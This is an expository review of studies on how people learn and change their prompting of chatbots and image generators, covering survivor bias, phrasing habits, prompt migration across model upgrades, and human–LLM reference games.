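Comparing experienced users with newer ones makes learning look more important. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) examined a week of conversations with its model Claude in February 2026. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations more often than newer users, by about 5 percentage points. Claude judged which conversations were successful. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

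Anthropic suggests that people may learn by using Claude, but acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical and that people who got poor results may have left. Comparing users at a single moment can't separate these explanations. Suppose every user is either a practised writer, who succeeds in 80% of conversations, or a casual user, who succeeds in 60%. The table shows three invented scenarios that produce the same 5-point gap. Nobody improves in the first two.

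| What happened | Users from over six months ago | Newer users |
|---|---|---|
| Different people signed up | 75 practised and 25 casual: 75% success | 50 practised and 50 casual: 70% success |
| The same mix signed up, but more casual users left | 45 practised and 15 casual remain: 75% success | 50 practised and 50 casual: 70% success |
| Everyone learned | Each user rose from 70% to 75% | Each user is still at 70% |

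The first row is a cohort effect, a difference between groups who started at different times. The second is survivor bias, which arises when researchers see only the people who stayed. Comparing users on the same task doesn't remove either one, since a practised writer may still do better than a casual user. Following the same people would show whether they improved. Hicke and Tomlinson did this and found little improvement, but they studied a different product with older models, so Claude's users may still have learned.

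Knowledge of the subject is another stable difference that could look like skill at prompting. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. "Verified success", which required evidence such as passing tests, occurred in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. An accountant who has never written code but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert, and could presumably write a good request on the first day. But the rating also depends on how precisely the user gives directions, so it may partly measure skill at prompting.

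Comparisons between years have the same problem. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. More people pasted in code without saying what to do with it, or wrote "to English" instead of "translate this to English". Some of the drop came from later turns in a conversation, where the context often makes the action obvious, but the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

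Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to expect the model to work out more on its own, but say they can't separate this from the growth in ChatGPT's user base. The people who wrote "translate this to English" in 2023 may still write it, but newcomers who never did may now outnumber them. People also choose which conversations to share, and may have chosen differently in the two years.

### When people who struggle leave

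*Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows how users quitting can look like users learning. The researchers studied people in the United States who used a smartphone assistant in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. They calculated each request's perplexity, which measures how unusual its wording is to a language model trained on requests about the same subject. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, and "Show me hourly weather forecast" scored 17.1.

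In their first month, new users' requests averaged about 30% higher perplexity than existing users' requests, but the gap closed over the following months. Xiu and colleagues think it's plausible both that newcomers learned the usual wording and that those with higher-perplexity requests stopped using the assistant. Newcomers who soon left had an average perplexity of 10.6, while those who stayed averaged 7.5. If a group started with equal numbers of each, its average would fall from about 9 to 7.5 once the leavers had gone, even if nobody changed their wording.

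They also had reason to expect people who worded their requests unusually to leave. The assistant responded unhelpfully to about 20% of high-perplexity requests and 7% of low-perplexity ones. Users were less likely to return after an unhelpful response. This effect, adjusted for device, request and earlier activity, peaked at 3.2 percentage points about a day later and faded within about a week.

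Drop-out can also make a system look better than it is. Xiu and colleagues give an example in which 60% of users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return. A survey of the remaining users would then find 68% satisfied. With a 3.2-point difference in return rates, the same formula gives an error of less than one point. The real error could be larger, because someone who is dissatisfied in general may be much more likely to leave than someone who got one bad answer.

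The population trends in Copilot may also partly reflect which users stayed. Hicke and Tomlinson removed everyone who had used it before April, so their first daily samples contained only newcomers, while later ones also included heavy users who had kept using it. Their comparison by start date avoids this problem because everyone in it was active on four days or fewer.

### A few ways of asking

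*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) looked more directly at wording. The study used 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024, in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Blevins also used. The researchers separated the task in each session's opening message from the phrasing around it. In "please write a Python program", for example, "please" is part of the phrasing and writing the program is the task. One user began with "please" and "i need", but by the seventh session was giving bare instructions followed by "simple words only in 60 words".

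Zhu and colleagues turned each phrasing into a vector and measured its distance from the phrasings in the same user's previous one, three or five sessions. Most of these analyses covered 2,032 core users, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days. The distance fell as users had more sessions, so each person's successive phrasings became more alike.

The average could again have fallen because only people who stayed have a twentieth session, and they may have been more repetitive all along. Zhu and colleagues checked this by shuffling the order of each user's sessions and repeating the calculation. Shuffling leaves the same people at every position, so a fall caused by who stayed would still appear. The fall almost vanished, which means that people's phrasing did become more repetitive from session to session. They may have found a wording they liked, or they may have started bringing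 similar tasks one after another, but the shuffled comparison can't show which.

The researchers also counted how many different kinds of task and phrasing each user had tried. They counted a phrasing as new if its distance from every earlier kind was above a threshold, and did the same for tasks. The averages closely fit two formulas, where *n* is the number of sessions and ln is the natural logarithm:

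kinds of task ≈ 0.645 × *n* + 0.898

kinds of phrasing ≈ 1.004 × ln(*n* + 0.768) + 0.450

| Sessions so far | Kinds of task | Kinds of phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Users kept bringing new kinds of task in about two sessions out of three, but most settled on two to four kinds of phrasing after about five sessions. By the twentieth session, users tried a new kind of phrasing only about once in 20 sessions.

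The slowing count alone is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. If a user has always had four ways of asking but mostly uses two, the common ones appear in her first few sessions and the rare ones later. The count rises quickly and then slows, even though her habits haven't changed. The shuffled comparison is better evidence because her sessions would give the same result in any order.

Users did not converge on a shared way of asking. The average distance between two people's phrasings stayed at about 0.156 however many sessions they had, compared with 0.08–0.11 between one person's successive phrasings. Older systems seem to have pushed people much harder towards the same wording. In Zoltan-Ford's experiment, nearly everyone adopted the program's phrasing when it rejected anything else. A modern chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost any wording, so users get little indication that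 another wording would work better. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who gets a mediocre summary and assumes the model can't do any better.

A settled habit may also serve the user well. WildChat doesn't record whether people were satisfied, so it can't show whether they stopped exploring because they had found a good approach or because they didn't know about better ones. People also didn't use one style for everything. When they wanted emotional support, their phrasing differed from their usual phrasing by nearly twice as much as it did between randomly chosen sessions.

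WildChat identifies people only by hashed (scrambled) IP addresses, so a person who moves from home to a café can appear as two users, and a family sharing a connection can appear as one. Copilot's records identify users more reliably because they combine logins and cookies. Some WildChat users had probably also used ChatGPT elsewhere before their first recorded session. Automated use is another problem, since a script that sends the same template every day looks like a person with a very strong habit. Hicke and Tomlinson found that repeated templates made up 39% of the full WildChat collection, although the largest bursts came after the period that Zhu and colleagues studied.

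WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson report that their mix of tasks is closest to that of the heaviest Copilot users, and Anthropic reports that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does. Anthropic made that comparison during a pilot that let three outside research groups study about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The groups received only categories and percentages, so they couldn't see how an individual's wording changes. The longitudinal evidence therefore comes mostly from people using 2023 and 2024 models, and habits may differ with newer models that can work out more from a vague request.

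### Early choices and later habits

Zhu and colleagues interpret the settling as path dependence, in which small early choices reinforce themselves and shape what happens much later. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard layout. If they are right, a chatbot user who happened to start with "can you" would keep using it, but would have kept using another phrase if she had started with that. The habit could persist even if another wording would serve her better.

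They tested this with 13 common words and phrases. Users who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of their later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across the 13 words and phrases, the early users' later rate was between 5.7 and 49.4 times everyone else's. The ratio was only a little above 2 for the letter "b" and for a comma, which have little meaning of their own.

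Some people say "please" more than others, regardless of what happened in their first five sessions, and this could produce the same result. Suppose that 10% of people are polite and write "please" in 60% of their sessions, the rest write it in 2%, and nobody ever changes. Almost all the polite people will use it at least once in their first five sessions, and so will about 10% of the others. In later sessions, those who used it early will write "please" in about 33% of sessions and those who didn't will write it in about 2%, a 16-fold difference even though early use had no effect on anyone.

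Zhu and colleagues tried to account for this with a statistical model that gives each user a baseline tendency to use the word, and early use still had a large effect. But early use and the baseline are both fixed for each person, and the model assumes that they are unrelated. In the example they are closely related, so the model's estimate of the effect of early use would include some of the effect of politeness. They say that their data can't support causal conclusions. The same applies to their finding that people whose first few phrasings were more varied kept using the service for longer. People with many uses for a chatbot might both vary their phrasing more and have more reasons to stay.

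Researchers could test for path dependence by randomly giving new users different example prompts and checking months later whether their phrasing still differed. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a fairly similar experiment, which compared several ways of teaching first-year programming students at the University of Toronto Mississauga to write prompts that help them learn. The groups still differed clearly on an optional final exam question, which 431 of the original 534 students answered. Brief instruction can therefore have a lasting effect on how people write prompts when tested, though students may prompt differently when they aren't being assessed.

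Changing the model may also disrupt a habit. Zhu and colleagues found 246 users who had more than three sessions each with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which became fully available in WildChat's interface in October 2023. These users' last few phrasings with GPT-3.5 were close to one another, and many were nearly identical. Their first few phrasings with GPT-4 were typically at a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 from those, about as far apart as a new user's first attempts are from one another.

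Zhu and colleagues see this as renewed exploration. However, the sessions on either side of the switch were further apart in the sequence than the last few GPT-3.5 sessions were from one another, so gradual change could explain some of the difference. Users also chose when to switch, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task. Comparing them with people who stayed on GPT-3.5 over the same period would help rule out these explanations. Experiments that control which model people get have found that users can adapt within a single sitting, so the stable habits in these logs don't mean people can't change.

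## What happens to learned wording when the model changes

An upgrade can make learned wording out of date, either because words that used to have no effect now work or because words that used to help now make the results worse. Suppose an image generator handles colour words badly, so its users stop including them. If the next version handles them well, users who keep reusing old prompts will miss the pictures they could get by adding "neon" or "turquoise". The same users may have learned to add "highly detailed" because the old version drew sparse pictures. If the new version adds plenty of detail anyway, those words could produce clutter.

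An unchanged text prompt can also have a different effect on a new model. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, the new model may follow certain instructions more strictly, apply safety constraints more aggressively, or interpret an ambiguous phrase differently. The user who learned to ask for "two sentences" would probably still get two, because the phrase leaves little to interpret. Someone who relies on "short summary" producing three paragraphs is more likely to get a different length.

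### Running old prompts on a new model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the benefit of a model upgrade depends on new wording. In December 2023, the researchers asked people online to recreate a target picture and randomly assigned each person to one of three OpenAI image generators: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with hidden rewriting, in which GPT-4 reworded each prompt before the image model received it. Participants did not know which one they had. Each had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned an $8 bonus. Like Midjourney, the generators kept no memory of earlier attempts, and participants knew this. The analysis covered 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

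As in a reference game, the researchers knew what every user wanted. They scored each image by its similarity to the target, using CLIP, a neural network that turns images into vectors. The same prompt gives a different image each time, so they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores.

People with the ordinary DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They were ahead from the first attempt, before anyone could have adapted, and stayed ahead through the tenth. Their prompts were 24% longer, and this difference grew over the session. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of both groups' prompts, so the extra words probably described the picture.

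To separate the model's contribution from that of the wording, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model.

| Prompts written for | Model that ran them | Score compared with DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 higher |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 higher |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 higher (not significant) |

Running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the newer model's gain. The other 49% came from the different prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3. Those prompts gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, so their benefit depended on a model that could use the extra description.

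The even split is a rough estimate. A later version of the paper estimates the contribution of the wording separately, at 0.0079 (p = 0.024). That implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so new wording could account for very little of the gain or for most of it.

The experiment shows that people learn different wording for different models. But each participant used only one model, so it doesn't show how quickly someone used to DALL-E 2 would drop the old wording after an upgrade.

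### Hidden rewriting

OpenAI tried to supply better wording automatically in DALL-E 3 by having GPT-4 rewrite users' prompts by default, usually adding detail. In the experiment, this rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3 (95% interval 40–76%). People whose prompts were rewritten beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069.

Jahani and colleagues looked at the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added details or changed phrasing in ways that didn't fit the target image. For example, a user who asks for a plain white cup may get one on a rustic wooden table. Rewriting that users can't see may also make it harder for them to learn how their wording affects the picture. If a user changes one word and the picture changes, she can't tell whether her word or GPT-4's additions caused it.

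OpenAI offered no way to switch off rewriting at the time, so for the comparison group the researchers put a hidden instruction before each prompt telling GPT-4 to use it as written. GPT-4 still altered 59% of those prompts, though less heavily. The 58% loss is therefore measured against lighter rewriting, and it might have been larger measured against none. The rewriting in the comparison group may also have affected the 51–49 split. If GPT-4 altered the shorter DALL-E 2 prompts more than the longer DALL-E 3 ones, some of the apparent benefit of users' new wording came from GPT-4 changing it less.

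### Designing a logo without a target

A later version of the paper adds a second experiment, run in mid-2025, in which another 1,857 people used the same three generators to design a logo from a short brief. This brought the total number of participants to 3,750. One brief described a family-owned brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target to compare the logos with, so a language model judged which of two logos better satisfied the brief. It made nearly 21 million comparisons, and the researchers converted the wins and losses into a quality score for each logo.

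DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but this time the new wording made little difference. The old prompts produced 92.7% of the gain when run on DALL-E 3. The new prompts added 7.2%, which was not significantly different from zero. Hidden rewriting had no clear effect either, with an estimated improvement of 3.2% and an interval from −5.6% to 12.1%.

Jahani and colleagues conclude that adaptation matters most when users have a precise goal and the model has to be steered towards it. That seems right, but the judge had only the brief to score logos against. Someone who had pictured a round badge with the tree in the middle might have reworded the prompt until she got one, and her score would not have reflected that. Human scores would have had their own problems, because when the researchers collected human ratings of about 19,000 pairs, the raters agreed no more than they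 would by chance on several briefs. The result therefore shows that rewording did little to improve the quality of a logo as judged against its brief, but leaves open whether it helped people get the logo they had in mind.

### When a better model calls for less effort

The paper also contains a formula for the two contributions. Output quality *Q* depends on the model's capacity *θ* (how faithfully it can carry out a prompt), the user's skill *s*, and the effort *x* that she puts into the prompt:

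*Q* = 1 − exp(−*θsx*)

Quality rises with effort but never reaches 1, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Effort also costs the user *k* per unit, so she chooses the amount that makes *Q* − *kx* as large as possible:

best effort = ln(*θs*/*k*) ÷ (*θs*)

The model effect is the gain when the user switches to the new model but keeps her old effort. The prompting effect is any further change when she then adjusts her effort. The table shows both effects for two upgrades, for a user with *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.1.

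| | Weak model improves (*θ* from 0.12 to 0.2) | Stronger model improves (*θ* from 0.4 to 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort before and after | 1.52, then 3.47 | 3.47, then 2.60 |
| Quality on the old model | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| Quality on the new model with the old effort | 0.262 | 0.9375 |
| Quality on the new model with the new effort | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| Model effect | 0.095 | 0.1875 |
| Prompting effect | 0.238 | −0.0625 |

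In the first upgrade, effort that used to be wasted on a weak model now improves the results, so the user puts in more than twice as much. In the second, the new model does so well that she puts in less. This lowers quality by 0.0625 but saves her about 0.087 in effort, so she is better off.

Jahani and colleagues write that a more capable model encourages users to put in more effort. Their formula implies this only while *θs*/*k* is below *e*, about 2.72. For the user in the table, effort rises until *θ* reaches about 0.27 and then falls. The latest version of the paper still makes the claim without this limit, although the formula for the prompting effect in its appendix becomes negative at the same point.

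This also matters for the appendix's argument that, when effort comes easily, adapting to a better model widens the gap between skilled and unskilled users. For small improvements, the gap widens only when *θs*/*k* is above *e*², about 7.4. In that range, adjusting effort already lowers quality, and the gap widens because skilled users lose less. In both experiments, the upgrade as a whole helped most at the lower end of the range of results, and the researchers found no significant sign that new wording widened the range.

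Longer prompts for DALL-E 3 fit the part of the curve where effort rises. Newer text models that infer more from short requests may be on the falling part, which would fit the growing share of ChatGPT prompts that leave out the action. But the formula treats a prompt as an amount of effort and ignores its words. Under the formula, the same effort always gives a better result on a more capable model, so an upgrade could never make an old prompt worse. Researchers have to study the effects of particular words to explain why prompts break.

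### Words that Midjourney users added and dropped

In *Learning to Prompt*, Lin (2025) followed 500 Midjourney users through the move from version 3 to version 4 in November 2022. They were committed users who had each written at least 50 prompts on each of four versions. Lin compared each person's last 50 prompts before version 4 came out with their first 50 afterwards.

People used words such as "realistic" and "detailed" less often, and made fewer mentions of rendering software such as "octane render". Version 4 produced realistic, detailed images by default, so people had less need for these words. They used more colour words and photographic terms such as "shutter speed", which the new version handled better. They also wrote more as they would to a person. In Lin's illustration, a prompt such as "cat, blue shirt, sitting at table, white background" becomes a phrase with "a", "wearing"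 and "with". The average prompt grew from 19.6 words to 22.9, and about a third of the increase came from common words like "a" and "the".

Several of the dropped words are of the same kind as the "magic words" that Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted. Users seem to have adopted at least some of these words to make up for one version's weaknesses. They knew the words could go out of date, and they kept public lists of what each version could do, including a spreadsheet of the artists' names each one recognised. Zhu and colleagues found that people who moved to GPT-4 began exploring again, but Lin's data show which kinds of words changed.

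Lin also ran old prompts on the new version and new prompts on the old one, and attributes 73% of the change in the images to prompts, 20% to the model and 7% to the combination of the two. The 73% can't be compared directly with the 49% attributed to wording in the DALL-E experiment, because the two numbers measure different things. Lin had GPT-4o describe each image, turned the descriptions into vectors, and measured how far changing the prompt or the model moved the description from the old image towards the new one. This method measures changes in the images' content, not whether the images got better.

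The 73% also includes differences in what people wanted. Lin took the final prompts from 1,000 sessions on each version and paired the most similar ones. Two paired prompts might both ask for a robot, one in a desert and one in a kitchen. Swapping one prompt for the other would change the picture a lot, even if neither user had adapted to the model. Lin could estimate the size of this effect by repeating the calculation with pairs of version 3 prompts.

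Lin argues that better models and new wording complement each other because both move the images in the same direction. But two prompts for different pictures would usually produce the same pattern. Counts of individual words are better evidence of adaptation, since they compare each person with themselves and the changes in the counts match what the new version did differently.

### Updates that are better on average but worse for the user

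Software engineers call an update backward compatible if whatever worked with the old version still works with the new one. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to people who make decisions with a model's help. These people learn where the model tends to be right and where it fails. An update that makes the model more accurate overall can still hurt the team if it introduces errors where the person had learned to trust the model.

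Suppose a model helps a doctor with 100 cases, of which 60 are routine and 40 unusual. It gets every routine case right but only half of the unusual ones, so its accuracy is 80%. The doctor learns where it makes mistakes, so she accepts its answers on routine cases and decides the unusual ones herself, getting 36 of them right. Together they get 96 cases right. After an update, the model gets 54 routine cases and 36 unusual ones right, so its accuracy rises to 90%. If the doctor carries on as before, the team gets only 90 right, because she accepts six wrong answers on routine cases. She would have to learn the new pattern of errors before she could benefit from the update.

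A simple measure of compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. If the new model still gets right all 20 unusual cases that the old one got right, it keeps 74 of the old model's 80 correct answers, or 92.5%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement of 10 percentage points and miss the six new errors.

Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods didn't produce compatible updates in the three high-stakes domains they tested. They propose retraining with an extra penalty for errors that the old model didn't make. A larger penalty protects what users have learned but can make the model somewhat less accurate, so the developer has to choose a balance. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by weighting the penalty towards the cases that matter to each user. This improved the trade-off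 considerably for some users and hardly at all for others.

The same measure works for the doctor, who had learned when to trust a model, and for someone who has learned how to word prompts. A developer can collect prompts that worked on the old model and count how many still work on the new one. An average benchmark score won't show this, because improvements on some items can hide losses on others.

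### Prompts left untested

Few developers seem to make that check. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined public GitHub projects that had to replace a model because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring it. Kim matched 5,139 code changes to official retirements and had two people check a sample, because many of the matches weren't actual replacements. An estimated 82% of the actual replacements came after the provider had shut the old model down, when developers could no longer run their prompts on both models and compare the results. More notice seems to help. For models that Anthropic retired with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of replacements came after shutdown, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice, although that service also took more planning to replace.

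Most developers just changed the name of the model in their code. Only 8% of the messages attached to the changes mentioned modifying prompts, and 4.5% mentioned a set of tests. Some developers will have revised their prompts without saying so, but they often seem to have used their old wording with a new model without testing it.

The breakages in Kim's data happened mainly because the old model no longer existed or its replacement rejected certain settings, so the data don't show how often the wording itself failed. Kim also reviews research on moving prompts between models, including a study in which accuracy dropped substantially unless the researchers optimised the prompts again for the new model.

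*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how one company, Tursio, moves its prompts to a new model. Its developers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until every test passes. They then check that the existing workload still runs properly, and add any new failures to the test set. The company's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

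### What developers now advise

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that wording written for an older model can cause problems in a newer one. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* and *Using GPT-6*, which also covers GPT-5.6, and from Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* and *Migration guide*.

| Wording from an older model | Newer model | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
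| A request that leaves the model to add extras | Claude 4 models | They follow instructions more precisely, so users may have to ask for the extras |
| Detailed instructions for each step | GPT-5.5 | Answers become mechanical, or the model considers fewer approaches |
| "Be concise" | GPT-5.6 | Answers are already shorter than GPT-5.5's and may become too brief |
| No instruction about length | Claude Opus 5 | Answers are longer than Opus 4.8's |
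| An instruction to check its own work | Claude Opus 5 | It already does this, so it checks too much |
| Unclear or conflicting notes in saved files | GPT-6 Astra | It may stop early to ask what to do |

The two entries about length show why no general rule about wording is reliable. A user who moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 might need to delete "be concise", while one who moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 might need to add it.

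These are mostly the companies' own observations, with little published evidence behind them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that shorter system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests. They also used 41–66% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI warns that results will vary. The longer prompts might have been too long for earlier models as well, so the comparison doesn't show that they had gone out of date. Running both sets of prompts on both generations, as in the DALL-E experiment, would show whether they had.

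Advice differs on how much of an old prompt to keep. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes OpenAI's recommendation to start over with the smallest prompt that does the job, then tune it on examples. By contrast, *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) describes an automatic migration method that starts from the old prompt and is designed to preserve the parts that worked while correcting failures on the new model. If a system changes the prompt only in response to errors, it can quickly overwrite instructions that were preventing other errors.

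Instructions that complete a request are more likely to remain useful with a new model than those added to suit the old one. "Include the delivery date" tells the model what the user wants, so it probably belongs in the new prompt. "Check your answer twice" may have been added only because an old model often made mistakes. A developer can't always tell which kind an instruction is, particularly if someone else wrote it, so removing instructions one at a time and repeating the tests after each removal is safer than deleting them all at once.

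Old wording in a saved file is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out that a user's message is only a small part of what Claude receives. The rest includes system prompts, memory and saved instruction files. Someone who wrote "always double-check" in one of those files a year ago may have forgotten it, but each new model will still receive it. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing such files before using GPT-6 Astra, which is more sensitive to them than earlier models.

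Both companies also offer automatic help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives a command that has Anthropic's coding tool update a project for the new model, and Willison notes that OpenAI's version includes some instructions for rewriting prompts. These tools could spare developers much of the work of adapting, but a developer who lets a tool choose the new wording learns less about how the model interprets it. People who only chat with an assistant usually have no test set, so they may not notice that the model has changed until a request they have made before gets a different kind of answer.

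## Whether people and language models form conventions together

A chat model keeps the earlier conversation in its input, unlike the image generators in the prompting experiments. If a user calls a figure "the ice skater" and the model picks the right one, both could go on using the phrase. Researchers have tested whether this happens by having models play repeated reference games, some with recorded human messages and others with live human partners.

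### Understanding short names without producing them

In 2024, Hua and Artzi tested five models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, in a game played with sets of four similar photographs. Each photograph was the target six times. When a model was the listener, it received messages that people had written to human partners in an earlier experiment. Those messages grew shorter as the game went on. When a model was the speaker, GPT-4 was the listener.

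When given only the rules of the game, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages in later rounds, and the two weaker models mostly repeated their first ones. When told to make each message shorter, the three stronger models did so but kept introducing new words. They settled on stable short names only when the instructions also told them to keep the important words from the previous message and to reuse the result once it could get no shorter. Hua and Artzi point out that instructions so specific to this game would not be useful elsewhere.

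The models did better as listeners. When GPT-4 saw each message in isolation, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% over the game because the later messages were short. With the history in its input, its accuracy rose from 89% to 91%. In a version that showed the photographs only once and kept their labels fixed, GPT-4 and Claude reached 100%. However, with fixed labels, a model can learn from the text alone that "red bus" goes with image B, without having to connect the words with the photograph.

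### Tangrams with alternating roles

Jones and colleagues let both sides adapt. Students played online with either another student or GPT-5, and nobody told them which. Each pair played 50 rounds, in five blocks of ten tangrams. In each round, the director wrote a description, the matcher chose a figure without asking questions, and both then saw the right answer. The players swapped roles every round. The researchers also ran games between two copies of GPT-5.

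| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block to last | 81% to 93% | 56% to 99% | 54% to about 70% |
| Words per description | 20 to 6 | 58 to 56 | About 30 in the last block |
| Word overlap with the previous block | 0.23 to 0.43 | About twice the human level by the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Descriptions that relied on an analogy | 68% | 5% | 24% |

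Mixed pairs improved on accuracy, length and overlap, but ended far behind human pairs on all three. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't take up. It mostly described the figures as arrangements of triangles and squares, while people said what the figures looked like.

The low overlap in mixed pairs is partly due to the measure used, Jaccard similarity. Suppose a person writes a six-word name and GPT-5 follows with 56 distinct words, including all six. Their Jaccard similarity is only 6 ÷ 56, or 0.11, although GPT-5 has reused every one of the person's words.

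A second experiment removed the difference in length. The researchers gave GPT-5 a "humanlike" prompt with instructions to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. Their example shortened "leaping dancer" plus details of the head, arms and legs to just "leaping dancer". They compared 39 mixed pairs using this prompt with 39 mixed pairs using the original prompt and with 32 human pairs.

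With the new prompt, 59% of GPT-5's partners thought they were playing with a person, compared with 12% under the original prompt. Descriptions in these pairs were as short as in human pairs, and 53% relied on an analogy. But accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below the human level, and overlap did not rise significantly. Long descriptions had therefore not been the main obstacle to understanding.

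Two copies of GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt did develop short, consistent names and identified the figures accurately. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair rather than an individual. But they had developed the prompt by running games between copies of GPT-5 and adjusting it until the descriptions looked human. A prompt adjusted during games with people might have narrowed the gap further.

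### Baskets with free conversation

A matcher can do little grounding without asking questions. Zeng and colleagues allowed unrestricted chat in a game closer to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's original. The director saw twelve baskets in a particular order and had to get the matcher to pick them out of 18 and arrange them the same way. Each pair played four rounds in fixed roles, with a new order each time. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly.

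| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person directs person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| Person directs GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 directs person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 directs GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |

People who directed GPT-5.2 shortened their descriptions by about 32 words per round, nearly as much as people who directed another person, but accuracy didn't improve. In one game, a director called a basket "the front facing rabbit with red eyes", and GPT-5.2 asked whether it had little feet. The director adopted this detail and by the fourth round was writing "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed it as the rabbit "with red eyes and little feet", restoring the detail the director had dropped.

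Accuracy fell sharply when GPT-5.2 directed a person. Its descriptions changed more and more from round to round, and it sometimes went through the baskets in the wrong order or described one the pair had already placed. One person spent two rounds asking careful questions to tell two similar baskets apart, and chose the right one both times. In the third round, GPT-5.2 should have described that same basket but instead described one shaped like a cat's head.

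This last kind of mistake is weak evidence about conventions, because a matcher who understands "the cat basket" will still put it in the wrong place if the director has lost track of the list. Pairs of AI agents may have made it less often because the matcher usually repeated the whole description and its position, which left a running record in the chat, while people mostly wrote "done".

Turning off reasoning may also have contributed. In follow-up games between two copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, accuracy in the fourth round was 92–100%, compared with 77% in the main experiment. These numbers are rough, because Zeng and colleagues ran each setting only once or twice and a single basket changes accuracy by 8 percentage points. They didn't run these follow-up games with people.

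They also criticise GPT-5.2 for constantly asking for confirmation, even in later rounds. Some of this came from their own prompts, which instructed the director to encourage confirmation and suggested that the matcher ask a confirming question even when only one basket fitted. The number of turns could not have fallen much either, because pairs of AI agents used about 30 from the start, and twelve baskets need about 24 if each takes one description and one reply.

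### High overlap between agents that never met

Pairs of AI agents reused many of their words in both experiments. Wang and colleagues compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 recorded human pairs to find out whether this reuse came from the agents' shared history. The pairs played a game with a board of 20 tangram pieces in various colours, and partners swapped roles after each correct guess.

They built each pseudo-pair, the control introduced earlier, from two real pairs, A and B, in four steps:

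1. Take a round from pair A, such as A's second description of a particular figure.
2. Search pair B for a round with the same target, at most one or two places earlier or later in the session. If possible, the two rounds should also have a similar number of turns and the same outcome, whether success or failure.
3. Repeat this for A's other rounds, using each of B's rounds only once, and keep the pseudo-pair if it has enough matches.
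4. Look for words and phrases that both contributors used, just as for a real pair, and compare the results.

Suppose that the people in pair A call a figure "the batman" and the people in pair B call it "the crown". Partners in each real pair use the same name, but a pseudo-pair made of one person from each has no overlap, because each name depended on a history that the other pair didn't share. Now suppose that the agents in both pairs write "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". The overlap is just as high in the pseudo-pair as in the real pairs, so it can't have come from anything the partners worked out together.

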